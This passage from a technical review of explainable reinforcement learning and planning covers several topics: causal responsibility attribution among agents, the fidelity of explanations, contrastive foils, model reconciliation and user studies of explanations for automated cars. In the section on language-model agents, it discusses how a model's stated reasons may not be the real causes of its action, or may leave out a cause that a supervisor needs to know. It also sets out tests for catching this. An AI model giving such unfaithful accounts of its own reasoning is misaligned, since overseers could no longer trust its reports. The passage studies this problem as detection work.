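Correctness rose for every model, but the comparison is biased towards AXIS. Gyevnár and colleagues scored AXIS on its best round, which they chose using the judge's own ratings of correctness and qualities such as completeness. The models without the simulator had only one attempt. Even if the simulator were useless, taking the best of several attempts would tend to raise the score.

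This problem affects the prediction results less, because the researchers did not use them to choose the round. With no explanation, the judge picked the right goal 56% of the time and the right action 53% of the time. With AXIS's explanations, the averages over the five models were about 66% and 57%. This is some evidence that AXIS helps the judge predict goals, but hardly any that it helps with actions. Llama's gain in action accuracy is large mostly because its explanations without the simulator were worse than none. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences.

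No people rated these explanations, and their ratings may differ from the judge's. The judge often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, details that people may consider unnecessary. The researchers plan a study with human participants.

### Who caused a joint outcome

After a crash or a failed treatment, people also want to know which agent's actions brought it about. Triantafyllou and Singla study this in decentralised partially observable MDPs, where several agents act together and each sees only part of the situation. Each agent has an *information state*, which holds the information from its past observations and actions that it uses to choose its next action. They turn the process into a structural causal model with variables for every state, observation, information state and action at every step. This shows that a causal graph can be built for several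 agents, although it may be too large to show people.

They argue that the usual definitions of cause give wrong answers when agents respond to each other. In one of their examples, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine. He chooses the water. An assassin watches him and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Halpern's modified definition allows us to hold the poisoning of the wine fixed and move the antidote to the wine. The victim then survives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had been in the wine, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim.

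Their own definition starts with a smallest set of actions that would have changed the outcome if all of them had been different. It then divides this set into the *cause* and the *contingency*, which is the other changes needed for the outcome to change. An action belongs to the cause if the agent's information state at that point would have been the same in the imagined version of events, and to the contingency otherwise. The assassin could have changed the outcome alone, so his action is the only cause.

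This definition is less convincing for the bottle that Suzy broke just before Billy's rock arrived. The bottle would have stayed intact only if neither had thrown, so if they decided independently, both throws are part of the cause under this definition, even though Billy's rock hit nothing. The definition allows changes only to actions, so it can't hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed.

### Escaping responsibility with a backup plan

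One can score an agent's responsibility with an adaptation of Chockler and Halpern's formula, which divides the number of the agent's own actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and contingency. Triantafyllou and Singla point out that an agent can manipulate this score. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water. He does it at the first chance, and would have done it at the second if he hadn't already. The victim would live only if both actions were different, so the assassin's responsibility is 1/2. If he had planned only one attempt, it would be 1, so planning a second attempt halves his score.

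They correct this by leaving the agent's own actions out of the contingency, which gives the assassin a score of 1 either way. They also replace the agent's highest score, which the older formula uses, with a weighted average over all causes of the outcome. Each cause the agent has no part in counts as 0, so an agent involved in more of the causes tends to score higher.

It still seems possible to manipulate the scores. Suppose a team would have succeeded only if Ann had acted differently twice and Bob once. If all three actions belong to the cause, Ann's score is 2/3. But if Ann's information state includes a record of her first action, changing that action also changes her information state at the time of her second. The second action then moves from the cause to the contingency, and her score falls to 1/2, even if she would have acted the same way with or without the record.

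The choice of definition and formula makes a large difference to how responsibility is divided. In tests with a card game for two teams of two, one five-round game that ended in a draw had 19 combinations of causes, alternative actions and contingencies. As the formula took more of these combinations into account, most of the responsibility moved from one partner to the other. Over 250 games, the largest total change in the partners' responsibility scores in any one game, after correcting the causes found by the older definitions, was 50–112%, depending on the formula.

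The method assumes that every agent's policy and all the chance events are known. The program searched every combination of alternative actions, which is possible only in small problems. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaces this exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the more promising combinations.

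### How much of the effect passes through other agents

We can know that a different action would have changed the outcome without knowing how. Suppose an AI system recommends treatment C, a clinician accepts it, and the patient gets worse. Recommending E might have led to a recovery, but perhaps only because the clinician would have rejected E and chosen something better. The AI's choice of C would then look like a serious mistake, even though E is no better for the patient than C.

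Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, isolate the part of the effect that passes through the clinician. They work out what the clinician would have done after a recommendation of E, then replay the episode with those actions while keeping the AI's actions unchanged. Any change in the outcome must then come from the clinician's response.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), by the same group, splits the whole effect of an action into parts. In a simulated sepsis case, treatment failed after the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had given vasopressors instead, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of this, 0.374 comes from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 from the change in the patient's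 condition.

Triantafyllou and colleagues calculate the agents' part first and assign the rest to the patient's condition. To see why the order matters, suppose a patient received neither an antibiotic nor fluids, and died. If the clinician had given the antibiotic, the AI would have responded by adding fluids, and the patient would have lived.

| The patient needs | Total effect of the antibiotic | Through the AI's response | Through the patient's condition |
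|---|---|---|---|
| Both treatments | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either treatment | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the patient needs both, fluids alone achieve nothing, so the AI's response gets 0 and the patient's condition gets everything. If either is enough, fluids alone save the patient, and the AI's response gets everything. Calculating the patient's part first would reverse both rows. The sepsis figures of 0.374 and 0.446 could also change with the order, so they are partly a matter of convention.

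Shapley values, which average over the orders in which agents can be added, divide the agents' part between the individual agents. In the sepsis case, the AI's later responses get about 0.22 and the clinician's about 0.16. Each step of the treatment gets a share of the patient's part according to how much knowing the chance events at that step would reduce uncertainty about that part. Step 13 gets nearly all of it. These figures also rely on an assumption about how chance enters the model, and data cannot test that assumption.

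They suggest using the split to assign blame. A clinician might be expected to foresee the effect of a drug on the patient but not how an unfamiliar AI system would respond to it. Without the AI's share, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame. The total blame still has to be determined another way, because the 0.82 uses information from the failed treatment that the clinician did not have at step 10.

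The clinician's share of the agents' part also depends on how often the clinician overrides the AI. In an experiment with 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments, this share fell as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and it reached zero for a clinician who accepted every recommendation. This is reasonable if the share measures influence, since such a clinician changes nothing, but using it to measure blame would assign less blame to supervisors who supervise less.

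## Whether the explanation is true of the agent

A program that reports the causes of an action can be wrong about them. *Fidelity* is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the action. To measure it, one has to know whether the explanation is meant to describe the agent's own calculation, a simpler model fitted to the agent's behaviour, or the world in which the agent acts.

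### A skill that should have been available

An example from a commercial game shows how the answers can differ. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes bots for NetEase's fighting game Naraka: Bladepoint. Expert players follow a left attack immediately with a skill called ShengLong, but the bots tended to attack twice before using it. The bots ran on a neural network, so engineers recorded its choices, fitted a collection of decision trees to them, and calculated Shapley values for the trees. By these values, the main reason for not using ShengLong at one of the unwanted second attacks was that the skill was unavailable.

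By the rules of the game, the skill should have been available, but after an attack, a bug in the interface stopped the software from recognising that the bot was still on the ground, so the bot's input listed the skill as unavailable. Once the engineers fixed the bug, the bots learned the expert combination.

| "It attacked again because ShengLong was unavailable" | True? | Check |
|---|---|---|
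| Of the fitted trees | Yes | Calculate the trees' Shapley values |
| Of the neural network | Probably | Change only the availability input and see what the network does |
| Of the game | No | Compare the input with the rules |

The successful repair is good evidence that availability mattered to the network, but it is not quite the test in the second row, because the bots had to learn the combination after the repair. Changing the input alone might not have produced the combination.

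The fitted trees could also have misled the engineers about the network. Suppose the network had ignored availability and responded instead to an input that recorded whether the bot was in the air. If the two inputs always changed together in the recorded fights, trees that used only availability would predict every action correctly but give the wrong reason. More recordings of the same kind would not reveal the error. Someone would have to run the network with one input changed and the other held fixed.

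Nashed and colleagues describe methods that simplify the planning problem and explain the simpler one exactly, and others that simplify the finished policy, for example into a decision tree. Even an exact explanation of a simplified policy is true of the agent only to the extent that the simplified policy matches the agent's own.

### Wrong arrows and poor predictions

An action influence model, which traces an action's effects through to the reward, can have the wrong arrows or the wrong equations. Madumal and colleagues point out that data can test the arrows. Suppose the graph has no arrow from workers to money. If the number of workers still helps predict the next minute's money after accounting for everything that does have an arrow into money, either an arrow is missing or something outside the graph affects both. One can find an arrow that should not be there by setting the variable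 at its start by hand in a simulator and checking whether the variable at its end changes. Recorded play can mislead on both points if the agent rarely built workers, as Yu and colleagues found.

Madumal and colleagues tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action in six environments. They tried linear equations, decision trees and small neural networks.

| Environment | State variables | Actions | Correct predictions |
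|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 9 | 4 | 91–95% |
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | 82–86% |
| Taxi | 4 | 6 | 68–74% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 4 | 64–72% |
| MountainCar | 3 | 3 | 58–70% |
| BipedalWalker | 14 | 4 | 56–57% |

BipedalWalker, a simulated walking robot, did worst, which Madumal and colleagues put down to its continuous actions. Their model cannot handle these accurately.

These figures are hard to interpret as measures of fidelity. The equations contain no policy, so the program predicts the agent's choice with an extra rule, which picks the action whose equation predicts the largest change in a variable. A wrong prediction could come from a bad equation or from a bad rule. The printed rule also compares raw differences, so an action that changes money by 50 would beat one that changes the number of barracks by 1, even if the barracks mattered far more to the agent. Two separate tests would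 be clearer, one of how well each equation predicts its variable in new episodes, and one of how often a copy of the policy picks the agent's action.

Even a high accuracy score needs a baseline for comparison. In Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flaps to fly between pipes, Xiong and colleagues' agent chooses to do nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. A model that always predicts "do nothing" would be right about 91% of the time without explaining any of the agent's decisions. Measuring accuracy separately for each action would show that the model never predicts a flap.

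Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found no generally accepted measure of fidelity. They list 21 methods that represent an agent's policy or values in a readable form, such as a decision tree or a formula. Researchers reported how much reward the agent earns for all 21 methods, but fidelity for only one. Omitting fidelity is a problem if the tree or formula is a copy of a neural network, but not if it is the agent's actual policy, because then there is nothing else it has to match.

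Qing and colleagues describe a test for explanations produced after the fact. It changes the agent's actions in the states the explanation marks as important and measures the effect on total reward. This shows whether those decisions affected the result, but not why the agent made them. Forcing our robot onto the long path on a dry day lowers its expected reward from 7 to 6, whether it chose the short path because the ground was dry or because of a bug.

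### Imagined states that cannot occur

Tests that change state factors separately, as MeanRESP does, can produce impossible states. For example, if an automated car is 20 metres behind a truck and closing at 10 metres per second, changing only the time to collision from 2 seconds to 10 contradicts the distance and closing speed. Similarly, Nashed and colleagues point out that the method of Elizalde and colleagues varies factors even when the agent could never reach the resulting state from the current one.

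How much this matters depends on the agent. A planner that solves its whole MDP works out an action for every state in its model, including those it can never reach. Its action in an unreachable state is therefore a fact about the calculation, although a passenger may find it strange to hear about. A neural network learned from states it visited, or states much like them. Its output for a contradictory state is an extrapolation that training never corrected, so a change of action there is weak evidence about its behaviour on real roads.

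The obvious check is to test each imagined state against the rules of the environment. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) did this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* for a simulated bike-sharing scheme modelled on New York's. A neural network decides how many bikes to move, up to ten, and between which two of five stations. It takes 38 features as input, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station, and is penalised mainly for bike shortages. To explain an action, a program looks for a similar state in which the network would have acted differently.

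The researchers compared four such programs in 100 states where the choice of action mattered most. GANterfactual-RL trains a generator on recorded data to turn a state into one where the agent would act differently. The three versions of RACCER instead search states that the simulator can reach. The basic version builds a tree of possible action sequences. RACCER-Advance uses an evolutionary algorithm to look for future changes that would lead to a different decision, and RACCER-Rewind uses it to look for different past actions.

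| Method | Plausible states | Features changed | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | under 1 millisecond |
| RACCER, tree search | 100% | 31% | 191 seconds |
| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 57% | 35 seconds |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 59% | 71 seconds |

GANterfactual-RL also needed more than half a day of training beforehand. All four found an explanation for 99% of the states.

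A state counted as plausible if no station held more bikes than its capacity, lent out more than its capacity, or had a shortage as large as its capacity. A generated state could meet these conditions and still be impossible for another reason, so 82% is best read as an upper limit. The 100% scores are less impressive than they look, because a search through reachable states can hardly produce implausible ones.

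Reachable states have a different drawback. Even the tree search changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, and the evaluation doesn't show which of the 12 made the network act differently. Such a set is unlikely to be minimal in Halpern and Pearl's sense. One could restore the features one at a time and keep only the changes needed to alter the action, but restoring a single feature may again produce an impossible state. There seems to be a trade-off between using states that could occur and isolating what changed the action.

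The programs also accepted *any* change of action. Since the number of bikes is part of the action, a state in which the network would move seven bikes instead of six counted as a success, even though it doesn't explain why the bikes went to station 4. Gajcin and colleagues report no separate fidelity score. RACCER uses "fidelity" for one of its search goals, which is to reach the imagined state by a path the agent would be likely to take. Such a state is typical of the agent, which is useful, but it can still differ from the real one in ways that had no effect on the choice.

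### Coarse numbers and missing causes

An explanation of a planner's own calculation can be wrong too, because programs simplify the calculation to save time. Suppose the explanation is that the robot took the short path because that path's chance of success was above 0.6. One can check this directly by lowering the chance to 0.5 in the full planner, solving the problem again and seeing which path the robot takes.

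This would catch the error caused by cutting a loop out of the causal graph. When the robot can retry after every failure, the simplified graph gives a threshold of 0.6, but the true threshold is 0.13. With the chance set to 0.5, the full planner still picks the short path, so the explanation fails.

Rounding causes similar errors. Nashed and colleagues say that coarser steps trade accuracy for speed, and that the step size is hard to choose. If a program tests the chance of success only at 0.5 and 0.75, the results show only that the robot's choice changes somewhere in between. Three more tests, each at the midpoint of the interval that contains the change, narrow the threshold to between 0.59 and 0.63. This works if the choice changes only once, but the same tests would miss a third path that was best only between 0.51 and 0.55.

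The range of allowed values matters as much as the size of the steps. In the grid with four goals, rewards could range from −100 to 100, and the causes of the left turn were the rewards of goals 1 and 3. Ignoring the cost of steps and repairs, the robot would also turn right if goal 2's reward fell below about −118, or if goal 4's rose above 4,160. Widening the range to ±150 therefore adds goal 2 to the list of causes, and widening it to ±5,000 also adds goal 4. Each list is correct, but only for the range somebody picked, so the listener should know the range. An engineer can check an explanation by widening the range to see which causes appear, and might reasonably care about a reward of −118 but ignore one of 4,160.

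Replanning with a cited number changed can show that a reported cause is false, but it can't find a cause that the program never reported. Sampling mostly fails by missing causes, since it can overlook weak ones but does not invent them. Running the search again with different random draws gives some warning. If a cause turns up in three runs out of ten, others probably turned up in none. It is better to test a suspected cause exhaustively. The guarantee against false causes covers only the policy that the program samples. If that policy is a fitted copy, the program can report a real cause of the copy's action that had no influence on the agent.

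### What a neural policy does not contain

One can vary the inputs of a neural network that maps states to actions as freely as those of any other policy. But Nashed and colleagues note that the network contains no explicit rewards, transition probabilities or values for an explanation to cite.

Some networks do estimate the value of each action. For the robot on dry ground, such a network might output 7 for the short path and 6 for the long one. These values show that the network rated the short path higher, and by how much. But 7 could be a 70% chance of earning 10 or a 35% chance of earning 20, and the output doesn't distinguish between them. So the robot could not truthfully answer "because the chance of success was above 0.6".

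Engineers usually know which rewards they used in training, so they can ask whether the agent would have behaved differently under other rewards. To find out, they would have to train several new agents for each set of rewards, because two training runs with the same setup can produce different policies. The answer would be about how agents come to behave in a certain way, rather than what this network calculated when it made a particular decision.

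Xiong and colleagues tested explanations that score the importance of each input feature. One test sets the features scored most important to zero and checks whether the network still picks the same action. If the explanation is good, the network should usually pick a different one, while setting the unimportant features to zero should not change the action. Another test adds a little random noise to the features and measures how much the network's output for the chosen action changes.

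The two tests can disagree completely, as in these results for CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The results combine the scores for every possible number of altered features.

| Method | Same action, important features zeroed (lower is better) | Same action, unimportant features zeroed (higher is better) | Output change, noise on important features (higher is better) | Output change, noise on unimportant features (lower is better) |
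|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

TabularSHAP, the method from the fighting game that explains fitted trees, does best when features are set to zero. But adding noise to the features it rates as unimportant changes the output more than adding noise to those it rates as important. TabularLIME, which builds a local explanation around each state, shows the opposite pattern. Xiong and colleagues blame the noise test, arguing that perturbation lacks a solid theoretical basis.

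Neither test seems quite right as a test of causes. Zero is a value like any other, and in CartPole it means a centred cart or an upright pole, so setting a feature to zero is a but-for test with only one alternative. The noise test measures the wrong thing when the network outputs values, because a feature such as the robot's type of parcel can change the value of a path without changing the route. Noise can also be too small to reveal a real cause. For example, the robot stays on the short path if the chance of success falls from 0.7 to 0.65, but not if it falls to 0.5.

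In Flappy Bird, six of the seven methods failed the zeroing test because zeroing the "important" features left the action unchanged more often than zeroing the "unimportant" ones. Only TabularSHAP passed, with rates of 0.331 for the important features and 0.566 for the unimportant ones. The comparison somewhat favours all the methods, because Xiong and colleagues ranked the features in two ways and kept whichever gave the better result.

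Papers often report stability, the degree to which similar states get similar explanations, alongside fidelity. Stability is a poor substitute for fidelity, because a program that always gave the same reason would be perfectly stable. And an explanation should change when the robot's chance of success drops from 0.61 to 0.59, because the decision changes too.

### Reasons that a language model writes

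An agent built on a large language model can explain its choices fluently, but the model produces those explanations in the same way as the rest of its output. AXIS uses a language model to explain a separate driving program, whereas this agent's model is explaining its own choice, and it may have no better access to the causes than an outside observer. The model reads its earlier text as it continues, so a reason written before the action can help cause it, while one written afterwards cannot. Even with a reason written beforehand, the model might have chosen the same action whatever the text said.

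Causal tests still apply, because we can edit both what the model reads and what it has written. Suppose a language model directs our robot. Its instructions describe the paths and the weather and include a note that the dispatcher prefers the short path. The model writes that the ground is dry, so the short path is worth 7 and the long one 6, and it sends the robot down the short path.

The simplest test is to change the reason the model gave. We tell it that the ground is wet and the chance of success is 0.5. If it now picks the long path, the weather made a difference. If it still picks the short path, the stated reason looks false. But this may be another case of two sufficient reasons, like the pedestrian and the red light, because the dispatcher's note might have been enough by itself. We have to remove the note and change the weather again before concluding that the weather played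 no part.

Removing only the note tests whether the model left out a cause. If the ground is dry and the choice changes without the note, the note was a cause that the model never mentioned, though the model's remark about the weather could still be true. A model can pass every test of the reasons it states and still fail this one, and the omission may be what a supervisor most needs to know.

The third possibility is to edit the reasoning. We change "worth 7" to "worth 5" and let the model continue from there. If it switches to the long path, its choice depends on the written calculation. If it still chooses the short path, the written calculation may not affect its choice, or the model may have corrected the error using the figures still in its instructions. Reading what it writes next can help distinguish these two cases. The edited text can also be something the model would never have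 written, which brings back the difficulty with impossible states.

Language models often choose at random among likely continuations, so one run of each version proves little. Suppose the model picks the short path in 95 of 100 runs with its original reasoning and in 30 of 100 with the false figure. Some of that drop could come merely from editing the text. If the model still picks the short path in 90 of 100 runs when the reasoning is reworded without changing its meaning, then about 60 of the 65 points come from the false figure.

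People who only read the reasoning cannot make these comparisons, and their ratings of the stated reasons would not make up for that. Xiong and colleagues warn that human ratings can end up measuring how persuasive an explanation is, and a language model can write a persuasive reason whether or not it is the actual reason for the decision.

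## Choosing which causes to tell a person

A search for causes usually finds more than anyone wants to hear, and some will explain something the person did not ask about.

### One lane change, three foils

Suppose an automated car is in the middle lane of a motorway, 2 seconds behind a slow truck. The left lane is empty and there is a van in the right lane. The car moves left. The first row of the table gives the planner's value for each action, and each of the other rows changes one fact. (An empty right lane is worth slightly more than an empty left lane, because the car's exit is on the right.)

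| Situation | Stay in lane | Brake | Move left | Move right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | −50 | 6 | 9 | −50 | left |
| No truck ahead | 10 | 6 | 9 | −50 | stay |
| Left lane occupied | −50 | 6 | −50 | −50 | brake |
| Right lane empty | −50 | 6 | 9 | 9.5 | right |

The truck, the empty left lane and the van are all but-for causes of the move. MeanRESP scores each of them 1/2, so the scores do not help to choose between them. The foil does, because each change leads to a different action:

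- Why didn't the car stay in its lane? Because there was a slow truck ahead.
- Why didn't it brake? Because the left lane was empty.
- Why didn't it move right? Because there was a van there.

Someone who expected the car to brake will learn little from hearing about the truck, because the truck is as good a reason to brake as to change lanes. A program can avoid giving such unhelpful causes by keeping only those that would have led to the action the person expected (the foil) if they had been different.

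### Finding out which foil the person means

People rarely state the foil. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) gives the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. He answered as if the foil were robbing somewhere else, when the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all.

They used 15 short scenarios to test how people work out the foil, the alternative that someone asking a "why" question has in mind. One group of about 50 people read what someone did and a "why" question about it, then chose the foil from three alternatives. Three other groups of about 50 chose the alternative that could happen next (before learning the outcome), the one closest to what happened, or the one that could have happened instead. Across the scenarios, the first group's choices correlated most strongly with what could have happened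 instead (0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and what could happen next (0.58). People therefore seem to infer the foil by looking back from the outcome, although the "next" and "instead" answers also correlated strongly with each other (0.86).

In the lane-change example, a passenger may expect the car to brake as it approaches the truck. Once the car has moved left, the passenger knows that changing lanes was an option, and may wonder why it moved away from the exit. A program that always used the most expected action as the foil would then answer the wrong question. Using the planner's second choice, braking, is equally risky because it depends on the planner's values and not on what the passenger had in mind.

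Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models released between 2023 and 2025. The most common answer from Llama 3.1 70B matched the most common human answer in 12 of the 15 scenarios. GPT-5.2 matched in 10, Mistral 7B in 6 and Qwen2.5 7B in 5, the number expected from guessing. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they may do better when they have room to reason, and newer models may also do better. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why something happened.

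A car could offer buttons such as "Why not brake?" It could also guess the foil and name it in its answer, as in "I moved left rather than braking because the left lane was empty." If the guess is wrong, the passenger can see that and ask again.

Another option is to cover every possible foil. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) does this for agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. If no foil is given, its method considers all the valid ones and removes a reason only if it is irrelevant to every one. For the lane change, this would keep the truck, the empty lane and the van, and the passenger would have to find the right answer among them.

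Even a stated foil can be vague about time. "Brake" might mean slowing down for two seconds and then overtaking, or following the truck all the way to the exit. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) turns the foil into a whole policy by adding a bonus to the actions that the person asked about:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

Here $Q_t$ is the agent's learned value for an action and $Q_I$ is the bonus. With a bonus of 4, braking is worth 10, which is more than the 9 for moving left. The modeller can also set how many states the bonus applies to, which determines how long the car follows the foil before returning to its usual policy. The program can then compare where the two policies lead.

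### Four rules for choosing

Several causes may remain even when the foil is known. Suppose the passenger asks why the car did not stay in its lane, and the search finds that the truck was slow, that the truck was close, and that the car was driving at the speed limit. The car would have stayed in its lane if any one of these had been different.

One rule is to report the causes with the highest responsibility. Nashed and colleagues first remove every weak cause that is not an actual cause. They find that this helps but is not always enough, so they can then keep only the few causes with the highest scores. But the ranking is the same for every listener, whatever they already know.

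Each of the three causes is a complete answer on its own, so choosing the shortest explanation does not help here. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes the same problem with explanations that correct a person's beliefs. Several can tie for shortest, and people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

A third rule is to cite whatever was abnormal. Besch and Gerstenberg describe an argument by Kominsky and Phillips that people explain an outcome by imagining what should have happened, rather than just anything that could have happened. Cars often drive at the limit and close to other vehicles, but few trucks on a motorway go at half the usual speed, so this rule would select the truck's speed. But what is common isn't always proper. If most drivers on a road are speeding, a car that keeps to the limit is unusual even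 though it is doing what it should.

This rule also has to be applied after the foil. Otherwise everyone would get the slow truck as the explanation, including the passenger who wanted to know why the car did not brake.

The remaining rule is to tell the person what they do not already know. A passenger who has been watching the truck for a minute does not need to hear that it is slow, but might not know how close the car has come to the truck. To use this rule, the program needs an estimate of what the passenger believes.

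### Correcting the person's model

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from the idea that a plan puzzles someone when it is not the best plan according to their own beliefs. Let $M^R$ be the robot's model, $M^H$ the person's version of it, $C(\pi, M)$ the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, and $C^*_M$ the lowest cost of any plan in that model. A plan $\pi^*$ needs explaining when

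$$C(\pi^*, M^R) = C^*_{M^R} \quad\text{but}\quad C(\pi^*, M^H) > C^*_{M^H}$$

An explanation is a set of corrections to $M^H$, each taken from $M^R$. It is *complete* if $\pi^*$ is a best plan in the corrected model, and *minimally complete* if no smaller set of corrections achieves this. The program starts from the person's model and makes one correction at a time, planning again after each, until it finds the smallest complete set.

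Their example is a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, that has to carry a block to another place. It must tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may fall over. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. The person watching does not know three things:

1. Driving requires a tucked arm.
2. Driving requires a crouch.
3. Tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.

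So the person expects the robot to pick up the block and drive off, and does not see why it tucks its arm. Telling them only the first fact is enough, because the robot's four steps are then the shortest plan they can think of. Telling them only the second would make things worse, because they would expect a separate crouch and the robot's plan would seem impossible.

A later correction can also undo the short explanation. If the person learns that driving requires a crouch, but not that tucking produces one, the plan seems impossible again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further true correction can undo it. In this example, the shortest monotonic explanation contains the first and third facts.

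Model reconciliation resembles the Halpern-Pearl test. The mistakes the person still has after the explanation correspond to the witness set. With those mistakes in place, the plan makes sense with the correction but not without it. Checking the plan only with all of these mistakes in place corresponds to the 2001 definition. Monotonicity also requires the plan to make sense when only some of them remain, which corresponds to the 2005 definition.

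The original method covers planning problems without chance. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) extends it to MDPs, where the person's transition probabilities, rewards or discount factor may differ from the agent's. For example, the robot chose the short path on dry ground, worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, over the long path, worth 6. The table shows three people who expected it to take the long path.

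| What the person believes | Short path | Long path | Smallest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ground is wet | 5 | 6 | The ground is dry |
| The chance of success on dry ground is 0.5 | 5 | 6 | The chance is 0.7 |
| The chance is 0.5 and the long path pays 8 | 5 | 8 | The chance is 0.7 and the long path pays 6 |

(The first person is wrong about the current state and not about the MDP. The original method already allowed for this kind of mistake.)

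The third person needs both corrections. If told only the first, they would compare 7 with 8, and if told only the second, 5 with 6. But in the robot's calculation each number is a cause by itself, because changing either one to this person's figure would have changed the route. A program that reports only actual causes would therefore discard the pair and give the two facts as separate explanations. If it told this person only the higher-scoring one, they would still expect the long path.

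If the person names a foil, the corrections only have to make the plan better than that foil, which may take fewer corrections than making it better than every alternative.

Model reconciliation relies on strong assumptions. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) states two of them: that the agent's model is correct and that the agent has an approximation of the person's model. If the real chance of success is 0.5, the second person in the table was right, and the explanation would replace a true belief with a false one. Chakraborti and colleagues do allow the person to dispute a correction, which could change the robot's model instead. They also assume that the person can plan as well as the robot. Someone who accepts that the chance is 0.7 may still not work out that the short path is better.

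The robot can learn about the person's beliefs by talking to them. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot offers an explanation, the person assesses it, and the robot uses that assessment to improve its model of their beliefs before explaining again. This seems practical for a passenger with time to talk, but not for a driver who has two seconds to decide whether to take over.

### Which explanations people preferred

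Nashed and colleagues ran two online studies with participants from the United States and Canada. In the first, 189 people watched, in random order, three clips of a simulated car on a highway. The car's policy came from an MDP. After each clip, they ranked seven explanations by how well they thought each would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Four came from the causal framework, one for each type (F, R, T and V). The other three came from the older heuristics of Elizalde, Khan and Wang, which cover the F, R and T types respectively.

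The researchers compared every pair of methods with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one set of ranks tends to be higher than another. They found this order, where $\succ$ means "preferred to" and $\sim$ means that neither was preferred:

$$\text{causal F} \sim \text{causal V} \succ \text{Elizalde} \succ \text{causal R} \sim \text{causal T} \succ \text{Khan} \succ \text{Wang}$$

They report p-values below 0.0001 for these preferences. Because they compared 21 pairs, they lowered the significance level to 0.0024. The paper gives the uncorrected level as 0.5, but it must have been 0.05, since 0.05 divided by 21 is 0.0024. The test treats the two sets of ranks as independent, although the same people ranked all seven explanations. A test for paired data would have been more suitable, but differences this clear would probably still be significant.

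For each type of explanation that had a heuristic version, people preferred the causal version. But the type mattered too. People preferred Elizalde's heuristic, which cites state factors, to the causal explanations that cited rewards or probabilities. This fits Miller's finding that people are less satisfied by probabilities than by causes.

In a second analysis comparing the four types, participants preferred F to V, and V to R and T, which tied (p = 0.00001). The preference for F over V is less certain than this result suggests, because the researchers gave each type the rank of its best explanation, and F, R and T each had two explanations in the list while V had one. If everyone had ranked at random, the better F explanation would still have beaten the only V explanation two times out of three. When the researchers compared the causal methods directly, F and V tied.

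Nashed and colleagues think people preferred the causal explanations because they were more consistently relevant. In one of their examples, the heuristic's explanation for a move to the right gave only one reason, that the car had been in the left lane. The causal explanation gave that reason too, but added that the estimated time to collision in the left lane was 2 seconds and that the right lane was empty.

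The second sentence is clearly better. But it gives three facts and the first gives only one, so people may have preferred it for the extra detail rather than for the causes it names. Adding true but irrelevant facts to the heuristic's sentence until both were the same length would test this. Participants also could not see the policy, so they could not tell which facts had affected the car's decision. "The right lane was empty" would have sounded just as convincing if the car had ignored that lane. The rankings therefore show which reasons people find plausible and useful, but not whether the reasons are true or whether they improve anyone's understanding of the car.

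The shared wording may also have affected the result. Nashed and colleagues put every explanation into the same basic template, "The car [did this] because [these facts]", so that no method would benefit from better phrasing. But the template turned every output into a causal claim, which suits methods that look for causes, and some of the heuristics do not claim to find them. Wang's method, for example, was designed to tell people how likely the agent thinks various events are. "The car is 80% sure that the lane is clear" is a reasonable report of a belief, but "The car changed lanes because it was 80% sure that the lane was clear" gives an odd reason. The template may partly explain the low ranks of Khan's and Wang's methods, as may the changes that the researchers made to adapt some of the heuristics to their experiment.

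The researchers also had to write a phrase for each fact, and a natural phrase is easier to find for an empty lane than for a reward or a transition probability. People could therefore have preferred F-type explanations partly because their wording was more natural.

### Passengers and drivers

The second study tested whether people want different explanations when they can intervene. Some of its 199 participants imagined being a passenger who could not affect the car, and the others imagined being a driver who could press a key to signal that they wanted to take over. Each person saw 8 of the 12 combinations of clip and explanation, with all the explanations coming from the causal framework. After each one, they rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the explanation increased their trust, increased their understanding and was necessary.

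For each type of explanation, Nashed and colleagues pooled the three ratings and compared passengers with drivers.

| Type | Difference between passengers and drivers |
|---|---|
| F | not significant |
| R | not significant (p = 0.060) |
| T | not significant |
| V | significant (p = 0.0053) |

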